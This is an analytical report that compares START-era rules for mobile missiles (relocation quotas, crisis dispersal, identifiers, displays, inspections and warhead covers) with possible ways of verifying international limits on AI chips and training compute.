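The US State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* and the treaty text distinguish four ways a deployed launcher could leave its base. In a routine movement, it returned to the same base. In a relocation, it moved to a different declared place. In an exercise dispersal, many launchers could leave their bases at once to rehearse for an operational dispersal, which was for a crisis.

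The table gives the rules for each. A "display" was a request that the owner bring launchers into the open for satellites to photograph.

| Movement | Notice | Time limit | Quota | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine movement by road | None | None | None | Bases, through ordinary inspections and displays |
| Routine movement by rail | 24 hours before departure; within 24 hours of return | None | Half of all rail-mobile launchers at once | Bases, through ordinary inspections and displays |
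| Relocation | 24 hours before departure; within 48 hours of arrival | 25 days | By road, 15 percent of launchers or five, whichever is greater; by rail, 20 percent or five | The missile's serial number, reported on arrival |
| Exercise dispersal | Within 18 hours of the start and 8 hours of the end | 30 days | Two in any two calendar years; no limit on launchers | Up to 40 percent of the bases involved, after the exercise |
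| Operational dispersal | Within 18 hours of the start, with reasons; again at the end | None | None | Factory output throughout; other checks resumed afterwards |

The relocation quota limited how many launchers could be between homes at once to 15 percent of the force or five launchers, whichever was greater. For a force of 30 road-mobile launchers, 15 percent is 4.5, so five could be relocating, or one in six. For a force of 300, the quota was 45. The minimum of five mattered only to small forces, because 15 percent of 40 launchers is already six.

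The quota did little to slow an owner who wanted to rearrange its force. With 45 launchers moving at a time, a force of 300 could change bases in seven groups. Even if every group took the full 25 days, the whole move would be over in 175 days.

A road-mobile launcher could travel outside the deployment areas while relocating. During the move, its owner had to record its position at least once every four days, but sent these positions to the other side only after the launcher had arrived. The other side could then compare them with its own satellite pictures, but they were too old to help it attack the launcher on the road. The advance notice likewise gave the date, starting point and destination, but not the route.

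Exercise dispersals gave road-mobile launchers almost no extra freedom to move, since the launchers still had to stay in their deployment areas. Their main legal effect was to stop ordinary inspections and displays at the bases involved. Two exercises of 30 days each could close a base to these inspections for 60 days in two years, or about 8 percent of the time. Once inspectors had chosen to visit a base, no exercise could begin there until they had finished, so an owner could not use an exercise to escape that inspection.

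Suppose a base had declared 40 launchers and 37 were there when the exercise ended. The owner had to account for the other three by either taking inspectors to them or saying where they were and why. If the inspectors instead counted 38 at the base and the owner reported three more outside, the total of 41 exceeded the declared 40 and the owner had broken the treaty.

If five bases took part, the other side could inspect two. Choosing at random, it would have had a 40 percent chance of visiting a base with an extra launcher after one exercise, and a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once after two. This check would work only if the owner brought the extra launcher back to the base, because inspectors would not have counted a launcher that stayed in the woods.

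### Permission to hide

START kept SALT I's ban on deliberate concealment from satellites, but it exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas", along with shelters that protected weapons from the weather. A crew could therefore park under trees or cover its launcher with a camouflage net without breaking the treaty. Concealment at test ranges remained banned because each side wanted to see what kind of missile the other was testing and which launcher it used.

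This exemption was a large concession by the verifying side. It could not expect a satellite search of a deployment area to find every launcher, so failure to find one proved nothing. It had to base its count on monitoring at the factory gate, serial numbers and checks at the bases. In return, the owner accepted the boundaries and had no right to hide a launcher that relocated outside them.

### Dispersal in a crisis

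In an operational dispersal, launchers could leave their deployment areas. The treaty set no limit on how many could leave, how long they could stay out or how often this could happen, because both governments put survivability first. In a separate statement, they agreed to disperse launchers this way only in a crisis, when a side thought it necessary to protect its forces. Each side judged for itself whether there was a crisis, but both expected these dispersals to be rare.

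The dispersing side could suspend inspections, displays and nearly all notifications. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the negotiators chose these measures because they could endanger the forces or reveal militarily significant information. The other side could also suspend them immediately, without dispersing any of its own forces.

Some checks had to continue. Both sides still had to announce missile test launches, since an unannounced launch in a crisis might look like an attack. The monitors at the factory gates kept working. A side that stopped destroying surplus missiles under the treaty's procedures could not later claim to have destroyed some while nobody was watching.

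With these exceptions, a dispersal could hide the location of every mobile missile while leaving their number almost as well known as before. The other side still knew the initial stock, production and the number of test launches, and it did not have to accept missiles being destroyed out of its sight. Only reports of accidental losses were delayed. The main weakness was that the gate monitors counted missiles but not launchers, so a side might have built extra launchers during a long dispersal and paired them with its spare missiles.

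The dispersing side decided when to end the dispersal, but first it had to bring its launchers back under the normal rules, which required road-mobile launchers to be in their deployment areas or relocating. Within three days, a side that had suspended notifications had to send either all the missed ones or a complete update of its data with a list of unfinished movements. Inspections could resume after four days. For 30 days, the other side could also request two displays beyond its yearly quota of seven. The aim was to give both sides the information they would have had without the dispersal.

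### Permitted zones for chips

A compute agreement could borrow this structure. States would list their large data centers individually, as they listed restricted areas under START, and each site would have a ceiling on the number of chips it could hold. Following the rule about garages, the agreement could set this ceiling by limiting the site's power supply to what its declared chips need. At 1.2 kilowatts per H100, a site with a ceiling of 10,000 chips could have a supply of up to 12 megawatts.

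Smaller sites would lie inside listed zones. The state would report the total number of chips in each zone without naming the buildings, and could move chips within the zone without notice. These totals would be more detailed than a single national figure for small sites. A country with 100,000 chips at such sites might report five zones with 20,000 each. If inspectors found a chip in one zone whose serial number was listed in another, and there was no record of a shipment, they would have evidence of a violation without counting all 100,000 chips.

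| START | Possible rule for compute |
|---|---|
| Restricted area with at most ten launchers | Listed site with a ceiling based on its power supply |
| Deployment area in which launchers move and hide | Zone with a declared chip total and no list of small sites |
| Spares only at listed places, most of them 100 kilometers away | Spare chips only in listed stores without enough power to run them |
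| Relocation with notice and a quota | Shipment between zones, with a short time limit and a report on arrival |
| Operational dispersal | Crisis clause that hides locations but keeps records of use |

Copying the 100-kilometer rule directly would be useless, because a delay of a few hours matters much less for spare chips than for spare missiles. Limiting electricity at storage sites would be a better way to separate spare chips from the means of using them. A warehouse with a 100-kilowatt supply might store 30,000 chips but could run only about 80 H100s.

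The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval for shipments, which is far stricter than anything in START. Advance notice gives inspectors time to prepare, but it also reveals to a possible attacker where a large number of chips will be on a known date. Reporting the chips' serial numbers within 48 hours of arrival would keep the records accurate and reveal less. Inspectors could record the chips when they left a factory and check some of them at the destination.

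Copying the relocation quota would be dangerous. A state with 1 million H100s could have 150,000 in transit for up to 25 days. If it secretly installed them somewhere, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, or 300 times the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. Running them all at one site would take 180 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal, but the state could divide them among many smaller sites.

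A quota low enough to remove this danger would interfere with ordinary trade, because even 1,000 chips could finish a banned run in 12 days. A short time limit would be more effective. If every shipment within a country had to arrive within a week, the owner would have little time to unpack, install, use and repack the chips. A time limit would not work for chips that travel ready to run, such as a complete computing site in a shipping container. START's rules for trains would suit these better. They required notice before each departure and limited how many trains could be away from their listed sites at once.

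### Fixed power, movable models

A missile truck can hide on almost any firm ground in a deployment area, but far fewer places have the power and cooling that chips need. Suppose a zone of 125,000 square kilometers contains 200 buildings with enough power and cooling for 1,000 H100s, and the owner uses 40 of those buildings. An attacker who doesn't know which 40 has five times as many buildings to hit, compared with 6,250 times as much ground in the missile example. If the attacker can detect the heat from working chips, the owner may lose even that fivefold advantage.

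A movable site could run on generators instead of the grid, but regular fuel deliveries would soon draw attention to it. A container with 500 H100s would need about 600 kilowatts, and a generator of that size burns roughly 4,000 liters of diesel a day.

A zone could contain thousands of possible hiding places for a very small site. A group of 16 H100s, for example, needs about 19 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. Such groups are useful mainly for running models, so zones would offer real protection to a government that wanted its models to keep working during a war, but much less to one that wanted to protect a large training run.

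Negotiators should also define zones differently from deployment areas. A limit in square kilometers makes little sense because the number of suitable buildings varies so much from place to place. All of Taiwan would fit into one START deployment area more than three times. A better rule might require each zone to contain several suitable buildings for every one in use.

The other difference from missiles is that computing work can move without the chips. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can send it in about 27 minutes. An unfinished training run includes extra data and might be seven times as large, so sending it would take about three hours. Moving the chips would take days, and installing them usually much longer.

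START's 24-hour notice worked because the launcher and its missile had to travel together at the speed of a truck or train. Notice of chip shipments would not show where a computation was running. A state that expected inspectors at one site could move a forbidden training run to another and bring it back after they left, without moving any chips. START barred states from starting an exercise from a base that inspectors had already chosen. A useful equivalent for AI compute would require the owner of a site that inspectors had named to keep the work there and preserve its records until they finished.

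This kind of mobility also makes protection easier. A government that stored copies of its models at several sites and kept some chips idle could move its work after an attack, as most of Amazon's customers in the Emirates did. It would then have less need to hide chips in a crisis, and so less reason to suspend inspections. But to keep the same work going after losing any one of five equal sites, the government would have to leave a fifth of its chips unused in peacetime.

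### What a crisis clause would permit

Governments that saw their data centers as possible targets would probably still demand a crisis clause, as both superpowers did for their missiles. Applying the missile version to compute would be much more dangerous, because a launcher is unchanged after 30 days in hiding, but a chip that runs for 30 days may have helped to create a new model. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The owner could then return every chip to its declared place, and inspectors counting serial numbers would find nothing wrong.

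Shortening the suspension would not solve this. START allowed a side 18 hours to announce that a dispersal had begun, and the same chips could finish six banned training runs in that time. The right to suspend inspections is also mutual, so if one state stopped them, its rival could too, and each might start training for fear that the other already had.

A state might also be tempted to invoke the clause, since it could declare a compute crisis without moving any chips. Sending out a whole force of missile launchers, by contrast, takes a lot of work and alarms the other side, which probably helped make the promise of rare use believable.

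One safeguard would be to let a state hide chips during a crisis only if they stayed switched off. The state could remove these chips from listed sites and stop reporting where they were. Any chip in use would have to remain at a listed site or in its declared zone, under the normal checks. This would protect a reserve for rebuilding after an attack, but it would not satisfy armed forces that needed hidden chips to keep working. Inspectors would also have trouble proving that small groups of hidden chips had stayed off.

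The clause could suspend visits and location reports for chips that had to keep running out of sight, but require recording devices to stay in place. The devices would store their readings until the crisis ended, because transmitting them might reveal the devices' location. Whether such records could be made trustworthy is a question of workload verification. Even good records would arrive late. Late information was tolerable under START because an illegal missile found after a dispersal could still be destroyed. But a state caught with a forbidden model after a crisis could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a pocket-sized drive.

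A crisis clause for compute should therefore cover much less than START's. It could safely suspend reports of where small sites are and when chips move between them. It should not suspend the monitoring of chip factories or the recording of what large groups of chips are doing. If a state could suspend those records too, it could train models in secret whenever it declared a crisis.

### Counting the chips again

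The chip count could be restored after a crisis much as the missile count would have been. Suppose a state has 1 million chips when it suspends its reports. During the crisis, monitors at factories and ports record 40,000 new chips, and the state later reports that attacks destroyed 30,000. It should then have 1,010,000 chips, and it would send an updated list showing the site or zone of each.

Inspectors could test the list by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips. If 3 percent were missing, or about 30,000, a sample of 100 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 0.3 percent were missing, that chance would fall to 26 percent, and inspectors would need a sample of about 1,000 to raise it to 95 percent again. Three days might be enough to send the list, but collecting chips from hundreds of small sites would take longer. The agreement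 would have to allow time for this, but not enough for the owner to borrow chips from elsewhere.

Reported losses would be the hardest entry to check. START let a side remove a missile from the count after an accident by reporting the place, the date and, if known, the circumstances. Missile accidents were rare enough for the other side to look into each one. A data center burned in an attack could contain tens of thousands of chips with unreadable serial numbers, and its owner might have removed others beforehand. A strict rule would count every chip until inspectors had identified its remains, but this would penalize the victim of an attack, which could not replace its losses without exceeding its limit. A fairer rule would wait until inspectors had examined the ruins, then let the owner replace the chips it had reported in that building before the crisis. Any missing chip that later turned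 up would count as a violation.

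## Checking declared items by identifiers, displays and inspections

Under START's rules on bases and movement, each side knew how many mobile missiles the other should have at each base. To check those figures against the actual missiles, the two sides marked every mobile missile with an identifying number, displayed launchers in the open for satellites to see, and let inspectors visit at short notice.

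### A number on every mobile missile

Article VIII of the *START I Treaty* created a shared database of the items the treaty limited and required each side to report changes to it. The reports went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, government offices with a permanent link between them. The receiving center had one hour to acknowledge each report. The two sides also exchanged updated data every six months. They could publish the initial figures, but they agreed to keep site coordinates and diagrams secret from others.

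The U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to START's inspection rules, defines the identifier as a non-repeating production number. The owner applied the number using its own technology and could not change it later. An escort showed inspectors where to read the number. If it was out of sight, the owner had to copy it onto a part the inspectors could see.

Inspectors usually read only the number on the canister. They could read the number on the missile's first stage only if it was visible without opening the canister, or if workers took the missile out to destroy it. If an owner had switched missiles between canisters, inspectors might therefore not have noticed for years.

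START required identifiers only for missile types it classed as mobile. These included the American MX, although the United States kept its MX missiles in silos. New START later extended this requirement to all ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers.

A production number is easy to copy. If the Soviet Union had put the same number on two missiles, an inspector who saw either one would have found its number in the database. But the copy could have escaped detection only at the same base as the original, because anywhere else its number would not have matched the location in the database. It would also have had to stay in a different restricted area from the original, so that inspectors were unlikely to see both missiles on one visit.

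### Inspectors at short notice

Each side could make 15 visits a year to check the declared data, with no more than two to any one facility, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The 15 also included visits to certain listed sites to look for secret missile assembly. Inspections to check the number of warheads had a separate quota of ten.

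Inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site they wanted to see. The host normally had nine hours to get them there. The timetable was slower for road-mobile missile bases because their launchers might be far away in the forest.

| Stage | Rule at a road-mobile base |
|---|---|
| Inspectors name the base | The owner has 24 hours to bring its launchers back to their restricted areas |
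| One hour later | No missile, and nothing large enough to hold one, may leave the site |
| Inspectors arrive | The host briefs them for up to an hour, and they choose one restricted area before the briefing ends |
| Journey to that area | Up to 5 hours, or 8 if it is at least 100 kilometers from the maintenance facility |
| Inspection | 24 hours from the end of the briefing, or up to 32 by agreement |

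The inspectors could wait to arrive until the 24 hours were over. In that case, the owner had to bring back all of the base's launchers before learning which restricted area the inspectors would choose. Launchers that were relocating or in maintenance did not have to return. If a launcher was stranded, the owner had to give its coordinates or take the inspectors to it.

The recall also made satellite monitoring more useful. Launchers were normally allowed outside their restricted areas, so seeing one in the woods was not evidence of a violation. Once the 24 hours had passed, the owner needed an explanation for any launcher outside its area.

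Recalling a base's launchers for inspection left the base more exposed to attack, because the other side knew where nearly all the launchers would be for several hours. The risk to the whole force was small, since each side could carry out only one of these inspections at a time. During the first few months of the treaty, however, each side could check the opening data at up to ten sites at once.

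The host controlled much of what the inspectors did. They traveled with escorts in teams of no more than ten, and they could not use their own cameras. If something was unclear, an escort took two photographs and each side kept one. Measurements within 3 percent of the declared size counted as a match, to allow for manufacturing differences and measurement errors in the field.

A hypothetical example shows roughly how effective these visits were. A country has 300 road-mobile launchers in 30 restricted areas and keeps one extra launcher in one of them. If the other side spends five of its 15 yearly visits on these areas and picks five different ones at random, it has a 17 percent chance each year of visiting the area with the extra launcher. Over the 15 years that START lasted, the chance of doing so at least once rises to 94 percent. However, the owner could defeat these visits by leaving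 the extra launcher in the woods during every recall, as long as no satellite saw it.

### Displays for satellites

Article XII also let each side ask the other, up to seven times a year, to display launchers in the open so that its satellites could photograph them. Each request could cover restricted areas at only one base, containing no more than a tenth of all deployed road-mobile launchers. The owner had to open the garage roofs and put each launcher beside its garage or halfway out of it. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after the request, so it lasted at least six hours.

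A country with 300 launchers would have had to show at most 30 at a time. Its rival could see up to 210 in a year if it used all seven requests on road-mobile launchers, but those requests also had to cover missile trains and bombers. Neither side could request a display at the same road-mobile base more than twice a year.

A display was a weaker check than an inspection because it covered only launchers that were already in the restricted areas. Absent launchers did not have to return, so a display could reveal an excess of launchers but not a shortfall. Twelve hours was also long enough to drive an extra launcher away, though this was risky because the other side chose when to request a display and could watch the roads afterwards. Displays were also much cheaper than flying in a team, and at least 90 percent of the road-mobile force was not shown.

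### What the two sides disputed

START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission met whenever either side asked. After the Soviet Union broke up, its members were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Much of its work was administrative. For example, the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)* (2002) records that the delegates initialed new boundaries for nine sites on one day in June 1997.

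An August 2005 State Department compliance report, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes three disputes over Russia's road-mobile missiles. In one, Russia had declared nine SS-25 launchers in a restricted area at Drovyanaya and nine more at Yoshkar-Ola. Because it could not afford to finish the garages, it kept all 18 in the bases' maintenance facilities, where American inspectors could not carry out some of their usual checks.

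In August 2000 the United States temporarily agreed to hold warhead inspections and displays at the maintenance facilities (U.S. State Department, *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative*, 1995, a collection that runs to 2002). Each time, Russia also had to open any garages it had built in the matching restricted area, so that it could not hide extra launchers there. The United States reserved the right to end the arrangement if Russia did the same with other launchers. Russia later moved the missiles away and closed the two areas. The 2005 report still called the practice a violation but treated the matter as closed.

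Russia also stopped inspectors from measuring some missile canisters on launchers. By 2005 the two governments had agreed on how to settle this for the SS-25 and its successor, the SS-27, but had not yet put the solution into practice for the SS-27.

The third dispute was potentially more serious. Russia drove some newly built launchers to an undeclared "break-in" area more than 60 miles from their factory without reporting that they had left. Under START, a launcher counted from when it first left the factory, and the owner had five days to report it. The monitors at Votkinsk counted missiles, not launchers, so these reports were important to the launcher count. The 2005 report concluded that Russia "continues to violate" the rules on this point.

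The United States made mistakes too. Russian inspectors noticed a mock-up of a Poseidon submarine missile at the Washington Navy Yard museum. It had stood there since 1980, but the United States had left it off the list of missiles on display. American officials promised to add it at the next update.

Some disputes went unsettled. In 1999 the United States and Russia disagreed about whether launchers with training missiles could stay at the Plesetsk test range. The United States maintained that the treaty forbade this but said it would not object to 20 such launchers. It withdrew that statement a year later. Russia held a demonstration related to warhead inspections at a road-mobile base in February 2006, according to the U.S. Defense Department's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007).

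Even so, the State Department concluded in 2010 that Russia had kept within START's main limits for all 15 years (Collina and Crail, 2010, *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*). Rose Gottemoeller, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, told the Associated Press that the most significant disputes had been resolved, including one over the movement of SS-27 launchers. She also said that neither side had accused the other of violating START, which is hard to reconcile with the 2005 report. Her distinction between a violation and cheating, which she said "implies intent to undermine a treaty", fits the record better.

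In its own report, Russia complained that the United States had converted five missile silos in California into missile defense launchers. The two governments agreed to keep the remaining disputes confidential, so outsiders cannot judge all of them, according to The Moscow Times (2010).

The checks appear to have been sensitive enough to find small irregularities among declared items, even one involving a museum piece. The results are weaker evidence that no missiles were hidden, because most checks took place at sites the owner had declared.

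### Why one unregistered item matters

In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin explained how tagging missiles could simplify counting them. Each side would receive one tag for each missile the treaty allowed, and every missile would need a tag. The limit on the number of missiles would then become a ban on untagged missiles. A verifier who found one untagged missile would have proof of a violation without seeing the others.

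The tags would have to be hard to copy or move. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a tag made of tiny reflective crystals in clear plastic. When lit from different angles, the crystals produced a pattern that would be extremely difficult to reproduce. The START negotiators settled for production numbers instead of such tags.

Tags also make sampling possible. If a fraction *f* of all items is unregistered and inspectors check *n* items at random, the chance that they find at least one unregistered item is

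*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of items are unregistered, inspectors who make 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. They need about 3,000 checks for the same chance if 0.1 percent are unregistered.

The size of the whole stock hardly affects these figures, so 300 checks work as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000. But the danger of a violation usually depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Ten thousand unregistered chips are 1 percent of a stock of 1 million but only 0.1 percent of a stock of 10 million, so the larger stock would need ten times as many checks for the same chance of detection.

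The calculation also assumes that inspectors can sample from all items, including unregistered ones. If a state keeps all its unregistered chips in a secret building, no number of checks at declared sites will find them. Tags still make this cheating harder, because an unregistered chip can't safely use the power, cooling and technicians at a declared data center. The owner has to provide all of these separately and keep them secret.

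Fetter and Garwin's claim that one untagged item proves a violation needs some qualification for chips. The Poseidon mock-up was an innocent mistake on a fairly short list, and a register of millions of chips would contain many more such mistakes. If clerks fail to register one chip in a thousand, a country with 1 million chips has 1,000 unregistered ones without trying to cheat. A sample of 300 chips would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them.

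An agreement could deal with this by having inspectors check a larger sample after they find a first unregistered chip. With 3,000 checks, they could easily tell an error rate of 0.1 percent from a stock that was 1 percent unregistered, because they would expect to find about three unregistered chips in the first case and about 30 in the second.

### Giving a chip an identity

The simplest tag for a chip is a printed serial number, but this is about as easy to copy as the number on a missile canister. A secret number inside the chip is more secure. Nvidia's H100 has one, created during manufacture, and Nvidia keeps a matching public record. To check the chip's identity, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip uses its secret to compute a signature that only it should be able to produce, and the verifier checks the signature against the public record. The random number changes every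 time so that an old reply can't be reused.

An owner could still pass off a fake chip as real if the server forwarded the inspector's query to a real chip in another building and returned the answer within milliseconds. To prevent this, inspectors would have to cut the outside connections of the racks they were checking or query the chip directly with their own equipment.

A chipmaker working with its government could also give two chips the same secret, much like putting one serial number on two missiles. Inspectors could look for duplicates by visiting two sites at once, isolating both from the outside, and comparing the chip identities they find. START's rule of one data inspection at a time would prevent this, so a compute agreement should allow simultaneous visits.

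Seals could save inspectors some of this work. After checking a rack of 72 chips, they could close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the rack, and next time they would need to check only the seal. This works better for chips in storage than for chips in use, which need repairs. If 10 percent of chips fail each year, technicians have to open a 72-chip rack about seven times a year.

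A listed site with 10,000 chips would have about 139 racks, which would be convenient units to sample. Following the START timetable, inspectors should name the site first and choose the racks only after they arrive. Checking one chip in each rack would find any racks filled entirely with unregistered chips, but inspectors would need the larger random sample if the owner had mixed unregistered chips with registered ones. They would also have to stop staff from carrying chips out in the meantime.

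### Checking where a chip is

The same exchange of random number and signature can show roughly where a chip is. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the verifier's server sends the number, the signal has traveled at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without taking the secret out of the chip.

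By coincidence, a circle with a radius of 200 kilometers covers almost exactly 125,000 square kilometers, the maximum size of a START deployment area. A location check of this kind could confirm that a chip was in its declared zone without showing which building it was in, which is an advantage for a state that fears attack.

In practice, the check would be even less precise. If network equipment and the chip's own calculation add 3 milliseconds, the same reply takes 5 milliseconds and proves only that the chip is within 500 kilometers. Replies to several servers would narrow the area, and the chip's network address might reveal the building. The owner would therefore want to route replies through a shared relay in each zone, which would add some delay.

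A verifier could use these checks as a counterpart to START's displays. It might select a tenth of the chips in a zone and give the owner 12 hours to have them all respond to a remote query. This would cost far less than a visit. Chips that were broken, switched off or on isolated military networks could not respond, so the owner would have to produce them in some other way. The checks would also miss unregistered chips, because they would not be on the verifier's list.

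Work on location checks has so far aimed mainly at smuggling. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays. Customers could choose whether to install it. US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Starting 180 days after becoming law, the bill as introduced would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. It would also require exporters to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with.

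An American export rule is a poor model for an agreement between rivals, because only one side writes it and it mostly doesn't cover chips in American data centers. Foreign governments may also distrust the technology. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied having any. START avoided a similar problem by letting each owner apply identifiers with its own technology. If China did the same with its own chips, the United States would need to test a random sample as they left the factory.

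Scher and colleagues warned that current chips have weak security. A government could devote a laboratory to extracting secrets from a few chips. If it extracted enough of them, it could fake the presence of chips it had moved elsewhere. Location checks are therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

### Ten times as many sites

Dispersal increases the number of places inspectors have to visit, but not the number of chips they have to check. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips split equally among its sites, and inspectors pick 300 at random from the whole stock. If a team needs two days of travel and preparation for each visit and can check 50 chips a day, the effort grows with the number of sites as follows.

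| Sites | Chips per site | Expected visits | Team-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 26 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 95 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 259 | 524 |

Splitting the chips among ten times as many sites multiplies the work by about 7.5. Another tenfold split multiplies it by only about 2.7, because checking 300 chips can't require more than 300 visits.

Inspectors could travel less by visiting fewer sites and checking more chips at each, but a cheater could exploit this by keeping all the unregistered chips, 1 percent of the total, in one building. With 100 sites, START's quota of 15 visits a year would give inspectors only a 15 percent chance of reaching that building in any year, however many chips they checked elsewhere.

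START and New START involved few visits by this standard. In New START's first 11 months, the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, but the United States carried out only 16 inspections and Russia 17, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agreement covering hundreds of computing sites would need many more inspectors.

Owners could reduce inspectors' travel by bringing chips to them. The verifier would choose serial numbers at random, and the owner would deliver those chips to a neutral building, much as Russia recalled its launchers to their bases. The verifier would not learn where the chips were normally used. This would confirm that registered chips existed, but it could not reveal unregistered ones, because the owner would never bring them.

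Inspectors have to enter sites to find unregistered chips, and each visit reveals an address. A sealed list could limit how many addresses are revealed. For each small site, the owner would compute a short code from the address and a long random number, then give the verifier all the codes. The verifier could not work out the addresses from the codes. It would pick codes at random, and the owner would have to reveal the matching addresses and random numbers. The verifier could then recompute those codes to confirm that nobody had changed the list.

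With 1,000 sites on the list, inspecting the full sample of 300 chips would expose about 259 addresses, or roughly a quarter of the total. Limiting inspectors to 30 visits a year would expose 3 percent of the addresses each year. If ten of the 1,000 sites held unregistered chips, those 30 visits would have a 26 percent chance of finding some in the first year and about a 78 percent chance within five years, provided the owner didn't move them. Negotiators would have to decide how many years of uncertainty about unregistered chips they could accept in return for keeping most of the addresses secret.

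## Verifying how dispersed chips are used

Factory monitors, registers and site visits can show how many chips a state has, but not what the chips are doing. This hardly mattered for missiles, because an ICBM is a threat simply by existing. But an AI chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and to help train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and inspectors can't detect the change by reading its serial number.

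### What counting can verify

If an agreement limits the number of chips, an accurate count is all the verifier needs. Most other limits require more.

| Agreement | Would an accurate chip count verify it? | What else the verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total chips | Yes | Nothing |
| Cap on the share of chips used for training | No | Records of what each group of chips did |
| Cap on operations in one training run | Only if the state has very few chips | The same records, and proof that separate jobs were not parts of one run |
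| Ban on models with certain abilities | No | A way to test the models |
| Safety tests before a model's release | No | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 3.2 × 10²² operations a year, so just 32 of them could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in a year. A cap of 100,000 chips would therefore not prevent banned training, though the training would have to compete with permitted work for chips.

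### Counting warheads under a cover

START's warhead inspections were its closest equivalent to verifying how chips are used. The treaty counted each SS-25 as carrying one warhead. To check that none carried more, each side could make up to ten inspections a year, opening one of the other's missiles each time.

At a road-mobile base, the inspectors chose a restricted area and then a launcher inside it, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. By then the owner could no longer start work on the front of any missile there. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* describes the next steps. The owner could drive the launcher to a building of its choice while the inspectors kept it in sight. The inspectors searched the room for stray reentry vehicles and then sealed or watched the exits.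 Out of their view, workers removed the missile's nose covering and put covers over the reentry vehicles and the platform that held them. The inspectors had already looked at these covers and measured any hard ones. They could then look at the covered front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five meters away, and search the room again afterwards.

The covers were supposed to hide the design of the reentry vehicles without hiding their number. Some Russian covers were too large to show how many were underneath, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005). American inspectors also saw extra covered objects that Russia said were not reentry vehicles. Russia let the inspectors use radiation detectors to show that these objects were not nuclear. This settled only some of the American concerns,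 because START also counted reentry vehicles without nuclear warheads.

The two governments solved the problem for the SS-25 without changing the cover. In February 2006 Russia demonstrated the cover at a missile base, and both sides recorded its dimensions, including a length of 229 centimeters and an outside diameter of 134 centimeters at the front. At later inspections, the Americans would measure the cover twice and check that the averages were within 5 percent of those figures. They would also seal a cable threaded through the cover's rear frame and a cord tied to one of its spokes, so that nobody could take the frame apart or swap it while the inspectors were out of the room. According to a May 2007 statement published by the U.S. Defense Department, the inspectors would then record that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads.

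Russia had similar doubts about the American Trident II, a submarine-launched missile. The U.S. government's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) describes a comparable solution, in which inspectors watched workers measure the gap between the top of the cover and the top of the missile's third-stage motor. If the gap was within 3 centimeters of an agreed figure, the inspectors accepted that the missile carried no more than eight reentry vehicles.

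The 2005 report found Russia within START's main limits, and an oversized cover shows only that inspectors could not confirm the number of warheads. Still, the Washington Times (2010) reported specialists' fears that blocked warhead inspections could let Russia build up a large hidden stockpile. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, inspectors under the later New START treaty verified the actual number of warheads on a missile, while START inspectors checked only that the number did not exceed the one attributed to that missile type.

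An agreement on compute would need something like the covers, because owners will not show a rival their models, data or code. It would also need records made while the chips were working, because a finished computation may leave no trace on them. START did not need such records. A missile's warheads stay on it until somebody removes them, so inspectors could find an extra one weeks after workers had installed it.

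### Recording the work and repeating a sample

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose that sites produce such records in a form the verifier cannot read. Baker and colleagues would have trusted computers repeat some of the recorded work. Together, the two proposals give roughly this procedure:

1. While the chips work, equipment at the site computes short codes from the data involved, including the program and the model. Like the codes in a sealed list of addresses, they commit the owner to the data without revealing it.
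2. The owner sends the codes to the verifier and keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some codes at random. The owner must send the matching data to a neutral data center, which both states have inspected and guard together, and where neither can read the other's data.
4. Computers there recompute the codes to make sure that the owner has not altered the data. They then repeat the computation and compare the result with the recorded one.
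5. They also run tests, some of which the verifier may keep secret, to see whether the work was within the rules. The two states learn only the outcome.

During a training run, the owner might save a copy of the model every hour. To check the work done between three and four o'clock, the neutral center would load the three o'clock copy, train it on the same data and compare the result with the four o'clock copy. The two might differ slightly even if the owner was honest, because chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. The parties would have to agree on a tolerance or require software that fixes the order.

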